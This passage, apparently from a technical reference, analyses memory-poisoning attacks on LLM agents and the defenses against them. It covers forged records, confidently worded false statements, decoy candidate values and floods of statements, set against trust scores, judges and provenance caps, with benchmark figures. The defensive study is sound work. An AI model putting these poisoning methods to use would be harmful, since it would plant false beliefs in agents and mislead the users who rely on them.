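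The false report in the coding assistant demonstration both announced a change and sounded confident, so the demonstration can't show how much each mattered. Comparing it with an equally confident "the database is MongoDB" would separate the two. Singh also designed both the assistant and the scenarios. Until someone runs that comparison, the threshold of five false observations applies only to literal vote counting, and a designer of an append-and-retrieve memory should assume that one may be enough.

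### Share without volume

Adding false records to a memory usually changes both the total number of records and the share that is false. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, kept the total fixed. In the Evidence Poisoning part of their benchmark, an agent learns a rule from four records of past work. All four are real in the clean history. The poisoned history keeps one of them and replaces the other three with forgeries.

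One case concerns duplicate support tickets. The shared record describes a successful merger of two tickets with matching account and order numbers. A real record in the clean history shows tickets with different numbers staying separate, while a forged one claims that merging such tickets worked well. The agent's model condenses the four records into a rule of at most 120 words and later sees only that rule. Pan and colleagues counted an attack only where the agent chose correctly both without any memory and with the clean one. The success rates, in percent, were:

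| Model | Multiple choice | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 44.1 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.7 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.5 | 82.9 |

So three forged records were enough to mislead some current models most of the time, without any increase in volume. The percentages are only roughly comparable across models because each model had its own set of eligible questions.

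This differs from winning a vote by three to one. In the ticket example, the remaining real record concerns tickets that do match, so it doesn't contradict the forged ones. The substitution also removed the real records that would have contradicted them, whereas a flood attacker can't delete records. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution changes the content of the records and the rule they support together. The experiment is closest to a flood that has already crowded the true records out of retrieval, and the table shows how often the model's own judgment then fails to prevent the error.

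Pan and colleagues also tested the forged records in a memory that stores each record separately and fetches two for each question. The attack succeeded on 110 of 219 eligible questions, or 50.2 percent. Forged records made up three quarters of the store but 83.5 percent of the records fetched. By this reference's own arithmetic, the real record was one of the two fetched about a third of the time, while a random search would have included it half the time.

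Checking the records for agreement didn't help much. Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard, a defense that has a model reason from each record separately and sets aside records that lead to unusual conclusions. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the defense intervened on 26.8 percent of the records in clean histories but only 16.2 percent in poisoned ones. Three forgeries written for one purpose agree with each other more than real experiences do. The attack's success rate on DeepSeek fell only from 66.2 to 63.9 percent, and on Claude Sonnet 5 it rose from 19.1 to 30.7 percent.

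Another part of the benchmark gave the agent six real records, three supporting each action, and varied only their order. When the models updated their rule after each record and the misleading records came last, DeepSeek V4 Flash adopted the wrong action in 53.7 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 33.5 percent. When they read all six records together, the rates were 0 and 1.7 percent. The count was tied either way, but when a memory rewrites its notes after each record, the result depends partly on which records come last.

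### How far deduplication helps

If repetition makes a false statement more influential, the memory could reject repeats. Checking for identical text takes little compute and stops the simplest floods, but an attacker can evade the check with almost no effort by using a language model to reword the statement.

Rewording doesn't seem to reduce the effect of a false statement, either. In Sharma's tests with three false memories and the random-draw defense, identical copies succeeded 92.7 percent of the time and paraphrases 96.2 percent. Paraphrases did slightly better even when the attacker added only one memory, so the advantage probably comes from the wording.

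A stricter check could compare meaning. It would have to treat "we run on MongoDB now" and "the database is MongoDB" as duplicates but keep "the database is PostgreSQL" separate, even though the last two are worded more alike than the first two. Embedding similarity may work poorly here because it partly measures whether two sentences are about the same topic. Reducing each statement to a subject, a relation and a value, as MemStrata does, is more promising for simple facts. It helps less against forged records like those in *MemForm*, which can describe different incidents that all support the same wrong rule.

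If the check works perfectly and stores each value only once, fifty observations of MongoDB become one, but so do the four of PostgreSQL, and every disputed fact ends in a tie. Deduplication removes honest corroboration along with the flood. Schuster and colleagues similarly accept that it would work in their simple experiment, but argue that a realistic system shouldn't remove repeats without regard to their source. Removing repeats only within a source would keep real agreement between sources, provided the memory can tell the sources apart.

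Deduplication is most useful against crowding. If the search groups records by value before it fills its ten places, both PostgreSQL and MongoDB reach the model, no matter how many copies the attacker has written. The model still has to choose between them, and deduplication doesn't help against a single report of a migration, because there are no copies to remove.

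## Trust inferred from how a statement is worded

A majority memory counts "I think it's MongoDB, but I'd have to check" and "I've just looked in the configuration file and it's PostgreSQL" equally, though most people would give the second remark more weight. Content-inferred trust also gives it more weight, by setting each observation's reliability, r, according to its wording. This works well when speakers are honest about how sure they are, but an attacker can choose whatever wording gets the highest r.

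### Reading reliability from hedges and assertions

In Singh's memory system, Nous, the component that extracts facts from a conversation also scores their reliability, r, using a fixed rubric. Hedges such as "maybe" and "if I recall" lower r, while definite phrasing and self-corrections such as "actually" raise it. The component has no access to the correct answer. Statements that Singh wrote to sound confident received a mean r of 0.95, and hedged ones received 0.23.

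With two candidate values, a reliability of 0.95 multiplies the odds in favor of the stated value by 19, and a reliability of 0.23 multiplies them by 0.3. A factor below 1 lowers the odds, so "I think it's PostgreSQL" would make the memory less sure of PostgreSQL, even though the speaker meant to support it. With five candidate values, the same hedged statement multiplies the odds of PostgreSQL against each alternative by about 1.2. (These factors are this reference's own arithmetic.) A designer who uses this update probably needs a lower limit on r, so that a hesitant statement has little effect instead of reducing confidence in the value it states.

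Singh tested the scores on the 60 synthetic scenarios that also served to test last-write-wins and majority voting. In four of the five groups, confident statements tend to be true. In the fifth, Singh inverted the relationship, so that the speaker hedges the true value and asserts a false one. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Method | Four realistic groups | Inverted group |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian update with reliability from wording | 100 | 0 |
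| Language model reading every statement | 90 | 17 |
| Last-write-wins | 67 | 42 |
| Most frequent value | 46 | 50 |

The first result is impressive because the language model was given every statement and still made mistakes when stray errors or unreliable remarks contradicted the truth. The scorer also handled hedges missing from its rubric, such as "supposedly" and "last I checked". With a larger set of phrasings that included these, the Bayesian update again scored 100, compared with 65 for last-write-wins and 40 for the most frequent value.

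But the two columns rank the methods in opposite orders. Singh acknowledges that the link between confidence and truth is built into the four realistic groups, so the perfect score shows what a memory can gain if the link holds, not how often it holds in real conversation. Among colleagues it plausibly holds fairly often, since people who are confidently wrong tend to lose credibility. The memory must also score a remark before rewriting it, since rewriting may remove the hedge.

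### The attacker chooses the wording

An attacker can word false statements confidently because it has no credibility to lose. Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative style, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", and the scorer gave them a mean reliability of 0.96. Hedged versions received 0.25. The authoritative false statements scored slightly higher than the confident statements in the earlier test.

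Singh cautions that the same person wrote the false statements and the scorer, so the result shows that an attacker who controls the text can control the score, not that any deployed defense would fail against a real adversary. A better scorer might give a lower r to a sentence that insists on its own truth, but the attacker could then write what an honest, well-informed colleague would write. If a scorer gives that colleague's sentence a high r, it has to give the same r to an identical sentence from the attacker.

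Scoring by wording can even make a flood cheaper, because honest people hedge and the attacker doesn't have to. Take four true observations of PostgreSQL, two candidate values and an even starting belief, and use Singh's mean scores for confident, hedged and authoritative false statements. If all four true observations are confident, the attacker needs four false ones to change the belief. If one of the four is hedged, three are enough, and if two are hedged, two are enough. A majority vote would take five in every case. Under the same update, an attacker could also weaken PostgreSQL by writing hesitant statements in its favor, each of which would cut its odds to a third. (All of this is this reference's own arithmetic.)

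### Adding more checks to the score

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a trust score that draws on more than wording. They built it for an agent that answers questions about patient records by writing database code. The attack used ordinary queries claiming that one patient's data had moved to another patient's identifier. The queries also told the agent to use the new identifier, so they contained an instruction as well as a false observation.

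A guard model first scored the agent's code for safety and relevance and its answer for correctness. The memory layer then adjusted the score by checking the answer against the dataset's labels and looking for dangerous code and phrases typical of the attack. It could also run the code again in an isolated environment. Only entries that scored high enough went into memory, and their scores fell with age so that old entries would eventually stop being retrieved. A deployed agent couldn't check answers against labels, because it wouldn't have the correct answers in advance.

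The researchers ran 101 poisoned queries against the defense twice, each time using a different model as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate entries reached the memory layer, which rejected them all, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the layer received 151 candidates and stored 82, each with a perfect trust score of 1.0. Of these, 54 were poisoned, and all 54 passed a simulation of the later retrieval check.

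Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the defense worked as a "confidence filter" rather than a "security filter", because it stored well-phrased attacks that the model rated with high confidence. But the implementation may have caused part of the failure. The stored poison contained the word "Knowledge:", which the paper lists among the phrases its input filter looks for. They also ran the test only once on each of two older models.

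### What tuning the threshold can achieve

The paper recommends calibrating trust thresholds more carefully. This wouldn't have helped in the Gemini run, where every rejected entry scored 0.40 or less and every accepted one scored 1.0. Any threshold in between would have let the same poison through. Louck (2026) tested calibration more directly in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. A language model scored each memory's maliciousness from 0 to 100, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked a memory. The test used three models, with 81 attack episodes and 27 legitimate ones. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as a payment. Utility was the share of legitimate actions the system allowed.

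| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 55.6 |
| 75 | 100.0 | 25.9 |
| 50 | 88.9 | 22.2 |
| 20 | 85.2 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Lowering the judge's threshold from 100 to 75 more than halved attack success without blocking any legitimate actions, so a judge may be worth having as one layer among several. But 21 of the 81 attacks (25.9 percent) still succeeded at that setting. At that rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once (this reference's own arithmetic). Only a threshold of zero stopped every attack, because it blocked every action.

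Louck explains that the malicious and legitimate memories both read as benign, so no score separates them. The attacks were hard for a judge to detect because the false content had passed through the agent's own notes or a trusted tool, or had come with made-up corroboration. Louck designed both the benchmark and a competing defense, and 27 legitimate episodes is a small sample. A stronger judge would probably do better than these three, particularly on claims that conflict with public knowledge, but it still couldn't tell from a sentence alone which database a private project uses.

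### Comparing memories with each other

If a single statement reveals too little, a defense can compare it with others. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, start from the finding that detectors built on language models miss 66 percent of poisoned memories when they examine entries one at a time. Their defense works in four steps:

1. It retrieves several memories related to the user's request.
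2. For each memory separately, the agent's model explains how that memory bears on the request, and the defense reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations.
3. It scores how far each chain departs from the others and discards the memories behind chains that depart too far.
4. It keeps the rejected chains as "lessons". If a later plan resembles one, the agent must revise the plan.

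If the search returns nine memories that lead to a PostgreSQL query and one that leads to a MongoDB query, the MongoDB chain stands out, however confidently its author wrote the underlying note. In *A-MemGuard*, Wei and colleagues report that the defense cut attack success by more than 95 percent overall and kept the highest accuracy on harmless tasks among the defenses they compared. Attacks that led the agent to write the poison itself were harder to stop, but the defense still cut their success by more than 60 percent. The ICML machine-learning conference lists the paper as a 2026 poster, whereas most other work on floods is still in preprint.

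The defense depends on its threat model's assumption that most of the memory is benign and only a small fraction is malicious. When that is true, ordinary records alone can offer protection. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a GPT-4o-mini agent without either of their defenses. When they gave it six legitimate memories before the attack, two of them about the targeted patient, attack success fell from 62 percent to about 7 percent.

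A flood is meant to make the assumption false. If seven of the ten retrieved memories lead to MongoDB, the three PostgreSQL chains stand out, and the defense may discard the true records. It could then store the honest reasoning as a lesson about what later plans should avoid, so the damage might last even after someone deleted the false memories. Wei and colleagues don't claim to handle this case. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave agents repeated false entries that supported one another. On a health-records task, the attack succeeded in 100 percent of trials with or without A-MemGuard. On two other tasks, A-MemGuard's presence made a small difference, with the success rate falling from 52 to 46 percent on one and from 48 to 38 percent on the other.

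### Plain false statements and the content filter

*Utility Under Attack* is the clearest test of whether a filter can recognize a false statement. Its author, Arulnidhi Karunanidhi, works for the company that makes Aegis, the memory system tested, and reports that two of Aegis's default defenses failed. These results are therefore more credible than a success would have been, though they cover only one system.

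Karunanidhi used LongMemEval, an established benchmark that hides the evidence for each question in a long chat history. For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it as fact. In one exchange, the user has 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number is 20. The exchanges reuse the question's wording so that a search will find them, but they contain no instructions or hidden triggers, and nobody refined them by trial and error. The 360 false memories made up about 1.2 percent of the stored material.

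Aegis checks every new memory in four stages. It checks the format, looks for secrets such as passwords, looks for known patterns of injected instructions, and has a language model judge suspicious or untrusted content. In a separate test, the full filter caught 83.2 percent of instructions hidden in tool results. It wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. (The paper's abstract gives 1.5 percent, but its results give that figure for the filter without the language model.) The filter rejected none of the 360 false memories.

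A filter could also compare each new statement with those already in memory and detect that 15 contradicts 20. It would then have to select which number to accept, which is the function of the update rule.

### Provenance as one term in a ranking score

Since the filter let everything through, the remaining defense was the search. Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum:

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust + other terms.

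Similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question. Trust depends on the channel, with 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages. Aegis therefore does use provenance here, but only as one consideration among several. Karunanidhi compared four arms on the same 120 questions, with results in percent:

| Arm | Accuracy | False share of retrieved memories | Questions where a false memory ranked first |
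|---|---|---|---|
| Clean memory | 85.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Poisoned, no trust weighting | 30.0 | 20.0 | 100 |
| Poisoned, default weight (wₜ = 0.15) | 31.7 | 20.0 | 87 |
| Poisoned, raised weight (wₜ = 0.35) | 47.5 | 8.8 | 2 |

Without trust weighting, the attack reduced accuracy from 85 to 30 percent. This isn't an attack success rate, because a question counts as lost whether the model adopts the false answer or declines to answer. The default weight made no statistically detectable difference, and the paper derives the reason from the formula. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory outranks one from the user's conversations whenever its lead in similarity exceeds

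0.7 × wₜ / wₛ.

With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, a false memory needs a similarity lead of 0.175 to outrank the real evidence. The false memories had a lead of 0.32 because they echoed the question. In the last arm, Karunanidhi raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which increased the required lead to 0.544, and false memories then almost never ranked first.

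Even so, accuracy recovered only to 47.5 percent. In the default arm, 20 percent of the 15 memories fetched for each question were false, which means that all three the attacker had written for it got in every time. At the raised weight, about 1.3 of the three still got in on average (this reference's own arithmetic). The formula penalizes each untrusted memory separately and doesn't limit how many may be retrieved. If the attacker had written 15 equally well-matched memories per question instead of only three, they could have filled most or all of the places in the default arm.

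A still higher weight might keep them all out, but Karunanidhi found that the raised weight was already excluding honest material. In a test where the memory contained no poison and the answers arrived through an untrusted channel, accuracy was 85.8 percent without trust weighting and 4.2 percent with the raised weight. With the raised weight, the search retrieved none of the real evidence for any of the 120 questions. The model usually responded that it didn't know, which is safer than giving a false answer, but someone who learned of a real database migration from an outside email would get no benefit from having it in memory.

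The raised weight worked better in another test, where it increased accuracy from 31.7 to 70.0 percent. Karunanidhi marked about 19 percent of the stored material as untrusted, although it was harmless, and then added the same poison. None of the harmless untrusted material contained answers, however, so excluding it also removed distractions, and Karunanidhi treats 70 percent as an upper bound. Results in real systems presumably fall between those of the two tests, depending on how much of the information the systems need comes from outside.

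The provenance term in *Forget to Improve* worked better because it also acted as a gate, so a high score on other grounds couldn't make up for an untrusted origin. Karunanidhi proposes a different limit, a fixed cap on the share of retrieved memories from untrusted channels. The cap would leave some room for outside evidence however many false statements an attacker wrote, but Karunanidhi has not yet built or tested it.

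## Caps on trust set by the source of a statement

An attacker can outbid a provenance term in a ranking score by matching the question more closely. A cap leaves nothing to outbid. Singh puts one on the reliability, r, of each observation:

r = min(provenance, content).

Provenance is the trust tier of the channel a statement comes through, content is a score for its wording, and r is the lower of the two. Suppose the web has a tier of 0.2 and the user a tier of 0.9. The wording of "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified" scores about 0.96, so r is 0.2 if the statement comes from a web page and 0.9 if it comes from the user. If the user says "I think it's PostgreSQL", the wording scores about 0.23, so r is also about 0.23.

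Wording may lower r because a hedge is useful information even from a trusted speaker. It may not raise r because sounding certain costs an attacker nothing. Other ways of combining the two scores lose this property or pay for it. An average would give the web page 0.58, and 28 such statements would then overturn four trusted ones. A product would keep the web page below 0.2, but it would also mark down the user's confident statements, from 0.9 to about 0.86. (These figures, and all the counts of statements needed to overturn a belief in this section, are this reference's own arithmetic. Singh's experiment didn't test them.)

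Louck traces this principle to Biba's integrity model, a computer security rule from the 1970s under which low-integrity input may not raise the trust of anything it affects. Aegis, the memory system in *Utility Under Attack*, similarly lets a program label its own writes as less trusted than its account allows, but never as more trusted.

The cap depends on a correct channel label. A tier of 0.2 would have kept trust low for the poisoned entries that earned perfect scores in the test by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues. But their attacker sent queries as a user would, so a memory that couldn't tell the attacker from a user would have given the poisoned entries the user's tier. Taking the lower of the tier and the content score also doesn't help when the content scorer is too strict, as in their other run, because the result is still too low.

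### What one observation does to the odds

Suppose a fact has n candidate values. When an observation with reliability r arrives, Singh's update gives the observed value a likelihood of r and divides the remaining 1 − r equally among the other n − 1 values. Each of those gets (1 − r)/(n − 1). By Bayes' rule, the odds of the observed value against any one of the others change by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

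new odds = old odds × r(n − 1)/(1 − r).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each observation adds a weight of

w = ln[r(n − 1)/(1 − r)]

to the log-odds of its value, and M identical observations add M × w. Their order makes no difference.

With two candidates and an r of 0.9, one observation multiplies the odds by 9, a weight of about 2.2. Four trusted observations of PostgreSQL give a total weight of about 8.8, or odds of 6,561 to 1. With an r of 0.2, the factor is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the weight is about −1.4. A web page that names MongoDB then divides the odds of MongoDB by 4, and fifty such pages divide them by 4 fifty times.

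This explains why the capped rule never failed in the flood experiment. Each false observation counted as evidence against the value it named, so a larger flood raised the memory's confidence in PostgreSQL.

The formula treats r as the chance that the source is right. In a choice between two values, a source that is right only one time in five is evidence for the opposite of what it states. Most designers who give the web a tier of 0.2 presumably mean that a web page provides very little evidence, which in a two-way choice corresponds to an r of 0.5.

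### Where volume starts to win

An observation has no effect when r = 1/n, because a source that is right that often is only guessing. Above that point w is positive, and a large enough flood wins. The number of false observations required is the smallest whole number greater than

4 × ln[9(n − 1)] / w,

if four trusted observations have a reliability of 0.9 each and all the candidates start out equally likely. The table gives the result for several caps and numbers of candidates:

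| Cap on r | 2 candidates | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | never | never | never | 22 |
| 0.3 | never | never | 27 | 14 |
| 0.5 | never | 17 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 22 | 11 | 9 | 7 |

Singh reports that the defense holds against any number of false observations for tiers up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. The neutral point for two candidates is 0.5, which suggests that the simulation used two. With three candidates, a tier of 0.5 would have failed after 17 false observations.

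The gap between 0.5 and 0.55 probably reflects the size of the simulated floods. By the formula, an attacker needs 44 false observations at a tier of 0.55, 55 at 0.54 and 220 at 0.51. An experiment that stops at 50 would show no failures until the tier reached about 0.544, close to the reported figure. If the trusted observations carried less weight, as the content-trusted rule's failure after one false observation suggests, failures would begin nearer 0.52. Singh could still have reported "about 0.55" if he tested tiers in coarse steps. Either way, a designer shouldn't treat 0.5 to 0.55 as a safety margin, because an attacker with a few hundred false observations could succeed in that range.

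### Cases the experiment left out

The right-hand column of the table is more worrying, because many facts in an agent's memory, such as a person's employer or the address of a server, have far more than two possible values. A tier of 0.2 is safe with two candidate databases but fails after 22 statements with ten. Among ten possible values, a source that is right one time in five does twice as well as guessing, so the formula correctly counts its statement as evidence. The mistake is to count 22 statements from one attacker as 22 separate pieces of evidence.

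An attacker may also be able to raise n, because Nous adds a value to its list of candidates the first time an observation names it. Suppose the list contains only PostgreSQL and MongoDB, and the four trusted observations have put the odds at 6,561 to 1 in favor of PostgreSQL. The attacker names eight other databases once each through a channel with a tier of 0.2. This raises n to ten without changing the odds between PostgreSQL and MongoDB. Each statement for MongoDB through that channel now multiplies its odds by 2.25 instead of dividing them by four, so eleven are enough to make it more likely than PostgreSQL. The attack takes 19 statements in total, whereas no number of statements for MongoDB would have worked with only two candidates. Accepting new candidates only from trusted channels would prevent this.

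A newly named value also gets a head start, because Singh's published rule gives it a small fixed probability (0.01 in the paper's worked example) however much evidence the memory holds for the current value. If MongoDB is new to the list, it starts about 100 to 1 behind PostgreSQL instead of 6,561 to 1. At a tier of 0.6, 12 false statements are then enough to overtake PostgreSQL, instead of 22. A real migration also becomes easier to record, needing three trusted observations instead of five.

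The negative weights also let an attacker who knows the rule plant a false belief by flooding the memory with true statements. With two candidates and a tier of 0.2, each web page that names the correct database, PostgreSQL, divides its odds by four. Seven such pages outweigh the four trusted observations, and the memory then favors MongoDB, although no source has supported it. Honest web pages would have the same effect by accident. This fault couldn't appear in Singh's experiment because every low-tier observation named the false value.

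A content score below the neutral point also turns a statement into evidence against what it says. If a hesitant sentence in favor of PostgreSQL gets a content score of 0.05, taking the minimum keeps that score, so each such sentence divides the odds of PostgreSQL by 19, and three are enough. The rule that wording can only lower trust is safe only if lower trust always means less influence, but below the neutral point it means more influence in the opposite direction.

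Nous also has a forgetting rule for facts that go unmentioned for a long time. The memory gradually mixes its belief with a uniform distribution, making it less certain. Once the mix is half original belief and half uniform, the odds of PostgreSQL have fallen from 6,561:1 to about 3:1. A flood at a tier of 0.6 then needs three statements instead of 22 to overturn PostgreSQL. Singh notes that the LoCoMo tests never triggered this forgetting, so they provide no evidence about it.

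### Treating low-tier statements as neutral

A simple fix is to give every observation from a low-tier channel zero weight, regardless of its content or the number of candidates. This is the same as setting the observation's r to 1/n. Decoy values, floods of true observations and very hesitant wording then have no effect.

Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, reached a similar rule in formal logic. In Hunter's example, a doctor tells a patient that the patient has a throat infection and that the jewel in the patient's necklace isn't a diamond. The patient should accept the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the jewel. Hunter represents this by recording which possible states of the world the patient trusts the doctor to tell apart. Here, the patient trusts the doctor to tell "sick" from "not sick", but not "diamond" from "no diamond". Before revising beliefs, the patient widens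 the doctor's report to include every state that the doctor isn't trusted to distinguish from the reported one, which leaves only the part about the illness.

If the patient doesn't trust a source to distinguish any states, the widened report covers all of them, and Hunter proves that the patient's beliefs don't change. If the patient trusts the source completely, the method reduces to ordinary AGM revision. Hunter's rule therefore gives up the Success postulate, which would require the patient to believe the latest report, and Hunter considers this desirable. Hunter mostly models sources that lack expertise and discusses deceit only briefly, but leaving beliefs unchanged is also a reasonable response to a possible liar, because an attacker who can predict that a memory will believe the opposite of a report can exploit that just as easily.

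Hunter's example also shows a weakness of giving each channel a single tier. A build server is a reliable source for which database a project uses, but not for a colleague's email address. A memory could store a tier for each combination of channel and subject, but someone would then have to set many more tiers.

Under neutrality, a true report from a low-tier channel has no effect either. If the project has moved to MongoDB and the only news of it comes in emails from outside, the memory will keep PostgreSQL no matter how many honest people write. No cap can both let true corrections through and stop every flood, because a weight of zero or less blocks every correction from the channel, and any positive weight, however small, lets a large enough flood succeed. The same is true of every rule that weighs each statement separately and adds up the results.

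### Rules in which evidence only adds

Some probabilistic memories don't even have a safe range of low values. They use Noisy-OR, a formula for combining several possible causes of one event. If each piece of evidence has strength pᵢ, the combined probability is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

P is the chance that at least one piece of evidence is sound, if the pieces are independent. Each additional piece raises P, and a statement supporting one value does not lower P for another.

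Under Noisy-OR, four observations of PostgreSQL at strength 0.9 give it a probability of 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999. Observations of MongoDB at 0.2 give 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which exceeds 0.9999 when k reaches 42. Reducing their strength to 0.01 only raises the number needed to 917, and at any strength above zero, enough observations would let MongoDB overtake PostgreSQL. Under the Bayesian update with two candidates, the observations at 0.2 would never have put MongoDB ahead.

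*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in BeliefMem, a memory that keeps several candidate conclusions for each attribute and shows them all to the agent with their probabilities. The design is meant to stop an agent from treating a temporary failure as permanent, for example by storing "this service is broken" after a few timeouts and never trying it again. BeliefMem limits every probability to 0.99. Two observations at 0.9 already reach that limit, so the third and fourth add nothing, and 21 observations at 0.2 would reach the same probability.

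The figure of 42 applies to plain Noisy-OR, but BeliefMem adds a rule for contradictions that makes it easier to mislead. When an observation supports a different value for the same attribute, the memory cuts the existing value's probability to 0.25. A new value enters with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, even if the language model that extracted it gave it a strength of 0.2. One false observation of MongoDB is therefore enough to put MongoDB first. By these published rules, the newest value always ranks highest, as under last-write-wins, but the agent still sees PostgreSQL listed at 0.25 and may decide to check.

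Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem by planting 102 wrong conclusions in a memory for household tasks in a text-based simulation. For each conclusion, they then supplied observations drawn from five valid and five misleading ones. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many conclusions as a memory that stored a single conclusion, and took 4.75 updates on average. This is evidence that BeliefMem recovers well when right and wrong observations are about equally common, but a flood is designed to make false observations outnumber true ones. BeliefMem also relies on a language model to judge the strength of each observation from its text, and does not cap that strength according to the observation's source.

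The open-source memory library zeph_memory uses Noisy-OR more cautiously. Its *belief.rs* (2026) applies the formula to uncertain facts in a waiting area, and the feature is off by default. The library discards any new observation with a strength below 0.3. It combines the rest and offers a fact for permanent storage when its probability reaches 0.85. Six observations at 0.3 are enough, as one of the code's tests confirms, and two at 0.7 would also be enough. Contrary observations never lower a waiting fact's probability, but before each update the library reduces it by about 1 percent per day elapsed. By this reference's own arithmetic, a fact supported by one observation at 0.3 each month would level off at a probability of about 0.62 and never reach permanent storage. The decay therefore stops slow repetition but does not affect a flood that arrives within an hour.

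In zeph_memory, a fact's strength currently comes from the extractor's confidence. The entry threshold could become a real defense if the library first capped that strength at the channel's tier. A channel with a tier of 0.2 could then never get a fact into the waiting area. This would be equivalent to the neutral rule and would hinder true corrections just as much.

### A limit on everything one source says

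A per-source total cap avoids the choice between ignoring a channel and letting it win by volume. It limits the combined weight of everything that one source says about a fact. If a source's observations of MongoDB have weights w₁ to wₖ, the source contributes

min(C, w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

to the log-odds of MongoDB, where C is the cap.

If the limit C equals the weight of one trusted observation, which is ln 9 with two candidates, and a web page's observations have a reliability of 0.6, the first five statements from one source multiply the odds of MongoDB by about 7.6. The sixth brings that factor to its limit of 9, and a thousand more change nothing. The odds of PostgreSQL fall from 6,561 to 1 to 729 to 1. Four such sources produce a tie, and five make MongoDB the more likely candidate. With a smaller limit of ln 3 for low-tier sources, it would take eight sources to produce a tie and nine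 to overturn the belief.

The two caps complement each other. The cap on each observation keeps a single confident sentence from changing a belief by itself, and the total cap keeps repetition from making up for weak evidence. Honest outside sources can now correct the memory if enough of them agree, which a neutral rule never allows. But safety then depends on how hard it is for an attacker to obtain five sources, which may be easy for someone with many accounts.

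The total cap must also apply to trusted sources, which can weaken a belief that looks secure. If all four PostgreSQL observations came from one configuration file, they count as one source and the odds are only 9 to 1. One false source then produces a tie, and two outweigh the file. If two observations came from the user and two from the file, the odds are 81 to 1, and it takes three false sources to outweigh them. A designer could exempt trusted sources from the cap, but then the agent would become more confident in a mistake in the configuration file each time it reread the file.

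Caps can make a memory slow to update when a source reports a change. Suppose a user has said "PostgreSQL" fifty times and then announces a migration. If the memory adds up weights for each value separately, the user's contribution to PostgreSQL stays at the limit, and one announcement can at best cancel it. It might be better to keep only the latest statement from each source and weigh the sources against each other. This last-write-wins rule is fairly safe within one source, since only someone who can already speak as the user can overwrite the user's statement.

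Singh's experiment doesn't include a total cap, and the most similar ideas limit something slightly different. Louck counts trusted parties instead of statements, so repeating an untrusted claim adds nothing. The retrieval quota proposed in *Utility Under Attack* would stop untrusted records from crowding out trusted ones, but honest websites and attackers' websites would still compete for the same few places. If two of fifteen places are open to the web and an attacker has written fifty well-matched pages, an honest page will probably not appear. Limiting each source within the quota would give the honest page a better chance.

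### What true corrections lose

Singh measured how much the per-observation cap reduces accuracy when a true correction arrives through a channel with a tier of 0.3. Accuracy on the contradiction scenarios fell from 100 percent without the cap to an average of 54 percent with it. It was 21 percent with a high level of noise and 88 percent with only occasional conflicts, and a real deployment could land near either figure. The coding assistant showed the same problem. When a true correction arrived through a low-trust channel, Nous gave the wrong answer and the append-and-retrieve version gave the right one.

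Singh attributes the loss to underweighting true corrections, but the formula suggests that the memory may have counted them as evidence against the truth. This would happen with two or three candidate values, because 0.3 is then below the neutral point. If the scenarios had that few candidates, treating the channel as neutral might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Rerunning the test with neutral weights would show how much of the 46-point drop comes from underweighting and how much from counting true corrections against the truth.

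*Utility Under Attack* found a similar loss in retrieval, where a heavy provenance weight excluded every answer that arrived through an untrusted channel. Karunanidhi argues that the loss should be proportional, so a system that gets 10 percent of the evidence it needs from untrusted channels would fail to answer about 10 percent of the questions it could otherwise answer. The paper also points out that an attacker could cause this loss on purpose by getting a legitimate source labeled untrusted, which would make its information impossible to retrieve. An overcautious administrator could do the same by mistake.

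Limiting trust by source doesn't always measurably reduce accuracy. In *Forget to Improve*, agents on different devices shared memories, and the provenance term cut the success rate of poisoning across agents from 62–64 percent to 3 percent. Accuracy was less than three percentage points higher with the term, a difference within the spread between runs. A provenance rule does little harm when trusted channels already supply most of what the agent needs, and the most harm when new information reaches untrusted sources first.

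Louck's design lets an agent act on outside information if trusted parties confirm it or the user approves the action. The system first checks whether any untrusted memory suggested the value that the action depends on, such as the account that will receive a payment. If none did, the action may proceed. Otherwise, the system looks for confirmation from at least two independent trusted parties, such as an internal registry and a bank. Two copies of the same web page don't qualify. If it doesn't find two such parties, it needs fresh approval from the user. The approval works only once and covers one specific action, including the tool, the value and the amount, so an attacker can't obtain approval for one payment and then change the recipient.

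Louck reports that this design allowed every legitimate action in a benchmark Louck built. The scenarios for those actions included trusted corroboration of the outside information, so the result doesn't show what happens when only one outsider knows the truth. The design also limits an agent's actions but not its beliefs, so an untrusted memory, labeled with its origin, may still influence an ordinary answer.

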